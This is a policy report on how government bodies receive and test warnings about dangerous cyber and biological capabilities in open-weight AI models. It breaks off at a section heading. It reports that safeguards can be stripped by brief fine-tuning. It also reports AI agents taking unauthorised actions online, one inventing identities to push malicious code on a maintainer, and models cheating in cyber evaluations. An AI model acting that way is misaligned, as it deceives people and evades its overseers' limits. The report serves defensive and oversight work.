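# What AI safety institutes, CISA and national CERTs can do when warned of dangerous capabilities in open-weight AI models

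## Open weights, uplift and the bodies that would be warned

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Testers in governments, companies and universities sometimes find that such a model can help people break into computer networks, or could help them make a biological weapon. A report of such a finding is a capability warning, even if nobody has yet used the model that way. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can respond by changing it or switching it off, but nobody can do that once the weights are public. The warning is then useful mainly to defenders, the people who can reduce the harm by other means: network operators, software maintainers, DNA synthesis companies, laboratories and health agencies. Most of them will never hear from the person who ran the test, so they depend for warnings on a few public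 bodies, which differ a good deal in what they can test, order and publish.

### What publishing the weights means

A model's weights are numbers set during training. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves. Beam, an open-weight model that the company Reflection introduced in November 2026, has 501.3 billion weights, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At one byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive, although running the model takes a server with several data-centre chips. Developers publish weights by uploading them to a public site such as Hugging Face, the main repository for such models. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

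"Open source" is usually the wrong term for these models, though people often use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The distinction between open weights and open source hardly matters for a warning, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and train it further.

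The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, and users only exchange text with it. The developer can therefore replace the model for every user at once, add a filter, close an abusive account or withdraw the service. Tse and colleagues note that when people run their own downloaded copies, a fix works only if they choose to adopt it, and someone who wants the harmful capability has no reason to. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A developer can release a hosted model's weights later, but cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

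The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* accepts this, but notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread and that a developer can make the model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Both steps probably help most in the first days after release, and neither removes copies already downloaded.

### Why safeguards do not settle the matter

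Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also ship a separate content filter. The filter is easier to defeat, since whoever runs the model can leave it out. Removing refusals takes slightly more work, but it can be done by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. According to UK AISI, undoing current methods takes dozens of examples and a few minutes. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge have been little more robust. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke the best methods.

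Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that rate is for the model as shipped, and a modified copy could have a lower one.

It is less clear how many people would try to remove safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. The largest models also need substantial computing power, which further limits the number of people who could do it. But Tse and colleagues observe that a competent team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for people without that skill to download.

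Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more robust defence. In research with EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the University of Oxford, UK AISI found that this could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. But developers have to do it before release, so it can't help someone who is warned about a model that is already public. A filtered model can also still use hazardous information that a user supplies.

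Anyone who assesses an open-weight model has to test what the weights can do after modification, since a refusal from the unmodified model shows little. The framework by Tse and colleagues recommends suspending release when a model crosses a red line, but for a model that assessors reclassify after release it offers only "ecosystem-level responses", which in practice means relying on other people's defences.

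### Uplift

Whether a model is dangerous depends on its uplift, meaning what it enables a person to do beyond what they could do using other available means. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines the usual sense of the word similarly, as a change in human capability attributable to AI access, but avoids it as a main label because it presumes an improvement that the evidence may not show. Journalists sometimes use a looser baseline. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) measures uplift against the person's existing knowledge, which makes almost any model look alarming, since a search engine also adds to what a person knows.

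For a cyber example, take the threshold that one AI developer set for itself and that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The model crosses the line if it gives a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of the subject, "material uplift" beyond public research and tools in discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating attacks on them. The assessors complain, fairly, that the developer never specifies what counts as material. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers a number instead:

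efficacy uplift = (expected probability of attack success with AI) ÷ (expected probability of attack success at baseline)

If an attack works one time in twenty without AI and one time in ten with it, the efficacy uplift is 2. The uplift is also 2 if the success rate rises from one in a thousand to one in five hundred. A network operator therefore needs to know the baseline success rate and the number of attempts, as well as the uplift, to estimate how many more break-ins to expect.

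The biological example shows how much uplift depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight groups of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' capabilities.

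*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted five hands-on laboratory tasks modelled on the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to a model produced no gain on the main outcome and some gain in cell culture. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones exist now, so the null result is weak reassurance about a model released this autumn. The trial does show that a good score on written tasks is not evidence enough of success in the laboratory, so a biological warning needs to make clear whether it is based on written tasks or laboratory work.

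No official method for measuring any of this is settled. The US testing centre at NIST, the federal standards agency, published the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February.

### Four things a warning may report

The word "warning" covers several different reports, and they call for different recipients.

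**A capability found in testing.** In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of its benchmarks measures whether a model can build a complete working attack on a given vulnerability. A report like this offers test results as evidence of what somebody could do, without describing an actual attacker or victim.

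A **failed safeguard** means that a model answers questions it should refuse. FedScoop reports that Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, ran about 30 models on 600 chemistry questions with possible harmful uses and found that the models mostly answered even when they had recognised the danger. The developer of a hosted model can act on such a finding the same day. For an open-weight model, the finding adds little except as a lesson for the next release, because users can easily remove the safeguard anyway.

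In cases of **actual misuse**, somebody has used the model to attack a network, say, and there are logs, losses and perhaps a suspect. Police and prosecutors have an immediate role. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (EO 14409), directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing computer-crime and fraud laws against people who use AI this way. Official planning is also moving towards incident response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, covering attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Procedures for such incidents fit capability warnings poorly, because a warning may have no event to report.

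**When someone uses a model to find a software flaw**, the danger lies in the flawed program rather than in the model. The program's maintainers can write a patch, and there are long-established ways to report the flaw to them.

A single test can produce more than one of these. A researcher who sees a model break into a widely used server program has learned that the model can do this and that the program has a flaw. A testing body should hear about the model's ability, but the program's maintainers need to hear about the flaw first, because they can't patch it if only the testing body knows.

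### The recipients

**CAISSI**, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of NIST, in the US Department of Commerce, and mainly tests AI models. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted by CDO Magazine, he said that censorship and regulation had gone on too long "under the guise of national security". The renaming changed less than his statement suggests. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed it as the same core mission under a new name.

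The present name followed in autumn 2026, after President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported the change on 30 September. Some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). In NIST's recent documents, "SI" means what most people still call AI.

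The centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and collaborative research on commercial systems. It gives the centre these tasks:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
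- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors;
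- coordinate evaluations and methods with other bodies, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence community;
- represent US interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation, and work for US dominance of international standards.

The list includes nothing about alerting network operators or the public. The agreements are voluntary, but that matters less for an open-weight model because the centre can download the weights like anyone else. The centre's political position is less certain. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the centre.

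**UK AISI**, the UK AI Security Institute, tests models and advises government. It was set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), assigned it evaluation, research and information exchange, and stated that it was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. DSIT hoped, however, that the institute's evaluations would act as an early warning system. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that it better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The institute's remit covers models "open or closed", according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). Official pages differ on which department it belongs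 to. The government website's entry, UK AISI's *AI Security Institute*, lists the Cabinet Office, while UK AISI's *About*, on the institute's own site, still lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

**CISA**, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is part of the US Department of Homeland Security and was created by Congress in November 2018. It mainly advises and alerts federal civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. EO 14409 gave it more AI-related work. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions new cybersecurity guidance and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities among the measures for CISA and other agencies.

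The **National Security Agency (NSA)**, founded in 1952, is an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Its role in AI is to test and classify models, largely out of public view. Under EO 14409, its director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as covered frontier models.

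The **National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)** opened in October 2016 and is the public-facing arm of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Like CISA, it advises organisations, issues alerts and helps with serious attacks. It is not a regulator. UK AISI was to work with the NCSC from AISI's 2025 renaming, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

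**CERTs**, or computer emergency response teams, receive reports of cyber threats and alert organisations in their own countries. The first began work at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled a large part of the early internet. Most countries now have a national CERT, housed in a ministry, an intelligence service or a communications authority. CISA does this job in the United States, and the NCSC does it in Britain.

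CISA, the NCSC and the CERTs handle computer security. A warning about biology can go to CAISI or UK AISI for testing, but none of the alerting bodies here normally sends alerts to laboratories or DNA synthesis companies.

### From receipt to action

A warning must pass through five stages to be useful: receipt, testing, decision, transmission and action. First, it must reach an official who recognises what it is; a report about a model can easily land in an inbox meant for software bugs. Somebody with the right staff and equipment then tests whether the model does what the report claims, and how much that adds to tools people already have. Next, officials decide how serious the finding is, what the law lets them do about it and who may know. The result must then reach defenders in a form they can use. Network operators need to know which products are affected and what steps to take, and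 seldom need a benchmark score. Finally, the defenders act. A DNA synthesis company might tighten its screening of orders, and a network operator might install a patch or disconnect a machine from the internet, though a hospital with nobody free to install the patch remains as exposed as it was before the warning.

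## How a warning reaches a government and what it must contain

A capability warning reaches a government because someone chooses to send it. No US federal law requires a developer to report that a model it has already published has turned out to be dangerous, and the closest state and European requirements apply mainly after something has gone wrong. Senders therefore depend on voluntary channels, most of which officials set up for other purposes, such as testing hosted models before release or collecting reports of computer break-ins.

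### Agreements with CAISSI and UK AISI

CAISI is the main US testing body, so it is the natural place to send a warning. Its closest contacts are with developers that have signed voluntary agreements, and NIST had announced five such agreements by May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

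Under the agreements, CAISI evaluates models before release and can assess them again afterwards. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, so a finding can reach people with classified knowledge of a threat. But NIST's announcement mentions no duty to tell CAISI about a discovery made after release, and no deadline for doing so.

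All the signatories except Anthropic have published open weights, though not for their strongest models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Google publishes the Gemma family, Microsoft publishes the Phi family, and xAI has released older versions of Grok. In May, the five signatories did not include the developers whose leading models are open, namely the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.AI and DeepSeek, and Reflection, the American company behind Beam. CAISSI can still download and test these developers' models, as it did with Kimi K3, but it has no standing arrangement to receive the developers' own test findings.

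Britain's arrangements are similar. In 2025 the technology department signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, which publishes some of its weights for research use. UK AISI also agreed a wider research partnership with Google DeepMind that December. The memoranda are statements of intent, and a company would break no law by withholding a finding.

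Developers can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that runs an information-sharing agreement among Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "concerning capabilities" specific to the most advanced models, so it is one of the few channels designed with capability findings in mind. Its members include Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of open weights. A government learns of a finding shared this way only if a member passes it on.

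### CISA's reporting channels

CISA accepts reports by web form, by email and on a 24-hour telephone line. Its forms are suited to reporting intrusions and flawed products. Someone who has only seen a model show a dangerous capability in a laboratory cannot answer their questions about which systems an attacker reached and when. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook on sharing information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, but it is mostly about attacks on AI systems.

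The reporting channels work better for a software flaw that the test exposed. If the program's maintainers do not respond to a report, the researcher can turn to CISA or to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which mediates between finders and vendors. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the Treasury leads under EO 14409, also handles these reports. The researcher still needs to report the capability finding separately to CAISI.

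A sender may also have trouble finding the right person at CISA. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. CISA's acting director had by then told staff that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, and any hiring since may have eased the problem.

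### The testing framework under EO 14409

EO 14409, a White House order, added a voluntary route for developers of the most capable models. Under the framework it describes, a developer first asks the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two sides choose which defenders get it early. The order bars the use of these provisions to require a licence or pre-approval for publishing a model.

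The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 4 August it told major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it as covering open-weight models made by US companies. Also on 4 August, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to be the world's preferred choice.

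No reversal has come to light since August, and a developer should assume that the exclusion still stands. It is hard to be certain because the text was secret, and CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), most open-source developers had not seen a preview either, and a coalition from left and right was asking for publication. A further executive order and an industry accord followed on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them, which does little to suggest a move towards wider testing.

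The exclusion changes little for a warning about weights that are already public, because the framework covers models before release. The order separately requires a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with no exception for open weights, so the NSA could presumably download an open-weight model and test it. The exclusion matters more before publication, when a bad test result could still persuade the developer to keep the weights private, because the framework gives the government no routine way to obtain that result.

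### What the law requires a developer to report

Suppose a developer publishes a model in March. In June its staff find that a fine-tuned copy can break into a common type of industrial controller, but they have no sign that anyone has used it that way. Four laws look as if they might require the developer to report this.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status | Does it cover the June finding? |
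|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | Has applied to the largest general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | No, but see below |
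| US, CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure operator | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | Binds nobody until CISA's final rule takes effect; CISA postponed the rule from October 2025 to May 2026 | No |

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that an efficiently trained model can stay below. Its list of critical safety incidents includes injuries resulting from stolen weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is injured, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The June finding fits none of these categories. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases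 a large model, but a later discovery about unchanged weights does not require a new one. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that kept repeating a reassuring claim after its own tests had refuted it could be violating it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Its reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only after something has happened that counts as an incident.

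Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to consequences such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a capability that nobody has used doesn't qualify. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety chapter promise to update the risk report they give the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think their earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. The June finding could well meet that test. However, Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and developers that haven't signed have only the Act's more general duty to assess and reduce serious risks.

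The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) puts the duty to report on the victims of attacks, so the developer would not have to report unless it was itself a covered operator. The statute also excludes events that imminently threaten a system but do not compromise it. Even a power company that learned of the June finding would have nothing to report under CIRCIA until an attacker compromised its systems.

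### What protects the sender

A company that voluntarily reports a problem with its own model risks the report leaking, reaching competitors or being used in a later lawsuit. EO 14409 provides for confidentiality, security and intellectual-property terms, but only for access to covered frontier models through the framework. A CAISI agreement can include similar terms. Without either, the company relies on general law. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without authority. Trade secrets matter somewhat less for an open-weight model than for a hosted one because the weights are public, but internal test results and training methods are not.

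Industry does not find this clear enough. Meserole asked for guidance on what companies may share with each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give an agency.

The 2015 information-sharing act offers stronger protection, including immunity from lawsuits over the sharing itself and an exemption from public-records requests. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, but Congress revived it that November in a temporary spending law and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A sender relying on it after that date should first confirm that Congress has renewed it.

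Even when it is in force, the act is poorly suited to warnings about a model's capabilities. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them. A description of a particular flaw the model found, or of the technique it used, would qualify. A statement that the model completes 40% of a set of attack tasks probably would not, because it describes no threat to a particular system. The act does not cover biological findings. Immunity for sharing also would not protect a developer from a claim that it should never have published the weights, which may well be its lawyers' main worry.

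### Researchers without an agreement

An outside researcher with enough hardware can test an open-weight model as thoroughly as its developer can, which is seldom possible with a hosted model, and has no commercial stake in the result. The first person to notice a dangerous capability in an open-weight model may therefore have no relationship with any government. CAISI makes agreements with evaluators, such as Scale AI, as well as with developers, but a university group or a lone engineer is unlikely to have one.

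Outside researchers also have less legal protection. SB 53 protects only whistleblowers who work for a developer and assess its risks. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research as computer crime, but private companies can still sue. Running a downloaded model on one's own machines is fairly safe legally unless the model acts on other people's systems, which can happen by accident. UK AISI disclosed in August that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov/FCW. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Researchers should therefore disconnect test machines from the internet before starting.

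Senders also have difficulty being believed. An official who receives an alarming email from a stranger cannot quickly tell whether the sender is an expert or a crank, so the best way to be believed is to send a report that the official can check.

### What a usable warning contains

Meserole argued that channels for sharing risks should favour "signal rather than volume", meaning information that someone can act on. The following is about the minimum a capability warning should contain.

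- The exact model and version, where the tester downloaded it, and a cryptographic hash of the weight files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets the recipient confirm that both sides have the same one. Names are unreliable, because anyone can upload a copy under a new name.
- Any modification. The tester may have removed refusals, trained the model on further data or connected it to hacking tools, and the recipient needs to know how much time and money that took.
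- The task (for biology, whether written or in the laboratory), and how the tester judged success. Exploiting a known flaw in an undefended practice program is a much smaller achievement than getting through a network that people are watching.
- The success rate, with the number of attempts.
- The cost of an attempt, including the hardware.
- The skill of the person at the keyboard, and each point at which that person had to step in.
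- A comparison with other tools. The tester should run the same task with an older open-weight model and with ordinary software, since without that nobody can estimate uplift.
- Who could be harmed, by product and sector if possible.

Success rate and cost need to appear together. Suppose a model completes an attack in 5% of attempts, at $8 each. A single attempt will probably fail. If the attempts are independent, though, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

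1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the success rate of one attempt. For 20 attempts that comes to about 64%, at a total cost of $160. An official who saw only "5%" might put the report aside. The formula is too pessimistic for a single well-defended target, where whatever blocked the first attempt may well block the rest, so the tester should also measure what happens when the model keeps trying.

The warning should leave out evidence that could do harm if it reached the wrong person, such as working attack code for an unpatched flaw, instructions for removing a model's safeguards, and almost any biological protocol. A sensible sender writes a short summary that could circulate widely without helping an attacker, states that further evidence exists, and hands it over only after the recipient has named a cleared person and a secure way to receive it. For biological findings, it is better to agree on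 the person and the method before writing the details down.

### How Washington received the Mythos warning

The best recent test of how governments receive a warning involved a hosted model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public and gave about 40 organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. This was close to an ideal capability warning because the sender was well known, wanted to be heard, and still controlled the model.

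Anthropic discussed Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials before announcing the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that about a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies about model security and how to respond to cyberattacks.

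On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chief executives to the Treasury to make sure they knew of the danger and were taking precautions. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. The warning passed quickly from the developer to these defenders, partly by luck. One source told Azhar, Méndez and Thomas (2026), in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say*, that most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings. Banks also have regulators who know them well and can summon them, while water utilities and rural hospitals have no equivalent meeting.

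The agencies that would normally inform such operators were less well placed. Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department, and CAISI was reportedly testing the model. Yet CISA had no access to it two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also notes that the agency lacked access weeks after release. The NSA did have access, as did its British counterparts, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April that they got it through UK AISI, Britain's testing body. In the United States, the Treasury and the National Cyber Director were still negotiating access for civilian agencies.

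The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was fighting this in court, which complicated the response. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive on 17 April with Bessent present, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that day described the meeting as a sign that the dispute might be easing. Bessent and Cairncross disagreed over their roles in the response, according to E&E News' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*. Their disagreement had deepened by June, after a further dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, that Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was too slow, and that several of the officials who knew AI best had left or were about to leave.

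Some warning did reach below the national level. California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), marked for unrestricted sharing. It described the restricted release and said that unauthorised users had got into Mythos through a vendor's systems, as Reuters had reported on 22 April. Anthropic revoked their access, which it could do only because it still held the weights.

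IFP concludes that the federal government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of notice. It notes that CAISI has an operating budget of about $15 million and thinks the centre needs $84 million. Meserole argued that the model's abilities followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. Both have reasons to take this view, since IFP wants more money for CAISI and AI companies fund Meserole's organisation, but the sequence of events supports them. If an open-weight model had the same abilities, CISA could download the weights at once instead of waiting for access, but so could attackers, and there would be no period of restricted release in which to arrange meetings.

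### The Super Intelligence Force and whom to contact

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the federal personnel office. Trump did not specify the task force's powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and Clayton expected oversight to develop through discussion, as it had in finance.

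None of the four is from CISA. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted the agency's absence the day after the announcement. Four weeks later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without the agency, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA may be contributing privately, and it keeps its formal role under EO 14409, which gives its director a say in the clearinghouse and in the threshold for covered frontier models. But infrastructure operators could now plausibly think that either CISA or the task force is the body handling AI threats in Washington.

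In July the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, introduced ANCHOR-CI, a process for partnering with industry that replaces arrangements the administration had scrapped the year before. It lets CISA's director add individual companies to the recognised infrastructure sectors. A former CISA official told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably join these sectors eventually, but that it was unclear whether the new process would improve on the old one. If AI developers join, CISA would have a regular forum for hearing from them, though most leading publishers of open weights are abroad.

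For now, someone with a capability finding about an open-weight model should send it to CAISI, and also to UK AISI if British defenders are exposed. They should send any cyber finding directly to CISA as well, because the Mythos case gives little reason to assume that another agency will pass it on. Evidence of misuse should go to the FBI. The Justice Department formed a group in November to coordinate its AI enforcement, and *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force. The Force is probably worth contacting only when a finding needs a decision from several departments at once, since a technical report sent there has no obvious way of reaching anyone who could test it.

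## How CAISSI and UK AISI test a cyber warning

Suppose a researcher warns CAISSI that a newly published model can break into a company's network without human help. Almost any capable model can write some attack code, so the testers have to find out how difficult an attack this one can complete, how often it succeeds and what it costs. They then compare it with models that attackers could already use. CAISSI and UK AISI use similar methods, and both have published enough about them for an outsider to follow the whole process.

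### Getting the model to run

An institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a hosted model properly, because the ordinary paid service has filters that block many attack tasks. It does not need permission to test a model with public weights, so it can start on the day of release. It can run the same files an attacker would run, and the developer cannot see its prompts.

CAISSI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It did not use Z.ai's service or other companies' hosted copies, which it notes could give different results. The model has 750 billion parameters, according to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. CAISSI ran a version compressed to about one byte per parameter, or roughly 750 gigabytes. An H200,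 one of the Nvidia chips it used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes at least six of them.

Compression or a wrong setting can weaken a copy of a model, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. CAISSI therefore began by reproducing two scores that Z.ai had published, on science questions and competition mathematics.

Setting up each new model quickly is burdensome enough that NIST looked for outside help in early 2026. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that NIST wanted companies that could get newly released open-weight models running fast, expand capacity at short notice and keep none of the data. It expected to award any contract by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June.

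Hosting also limited the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 to a selection of the usual cyber tests, according to NIST. The institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights.

### Short tasks

Testers usually start with short tasks that a computer can mark. UK AISI has 96 of them, covering skills such as finding vulnerabilities, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites and breaking weak cryptography. It used 70 for its main study of open weights, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, because it had older results on the same 70. They come in four levels:

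- 18 tasks for someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst;
- 25 for an apprentice with one to three years' experience in security;
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years;
- 8 for an expert with more than ten.

The small number of expert tasks is a weakness because the hardest tasks matter most for a warning about a strong model.

CAISSI relies on two public benchmarks. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult "capture the flag" problems, in which breaking into a program reveals hidden text that proves success. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The model therefore starts with a known flaw, like an attacker who studies a new patch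 to target machines that have not installed it.

ExploitBench gives partial credit by awarding up to 16 flags per vulnerability, from crashing V8 to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run the attacker's own program. The headline score is the share of all flags captured, which can be misleading. Kimi K3 scored 32% without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models achieved it on about 20. The number of vulnerabilities on which a model achieves arbitrary code execution is more useful to a network operator, since few attackers gain much from crashing a browser.

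A computer can score the flags a model submits, but people still have to read the logs to check for cheating. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. IFP points out that evaluators must also check whether a model brute-forced an answer or failed because the question was faulty.

### Attacks on a simulated network

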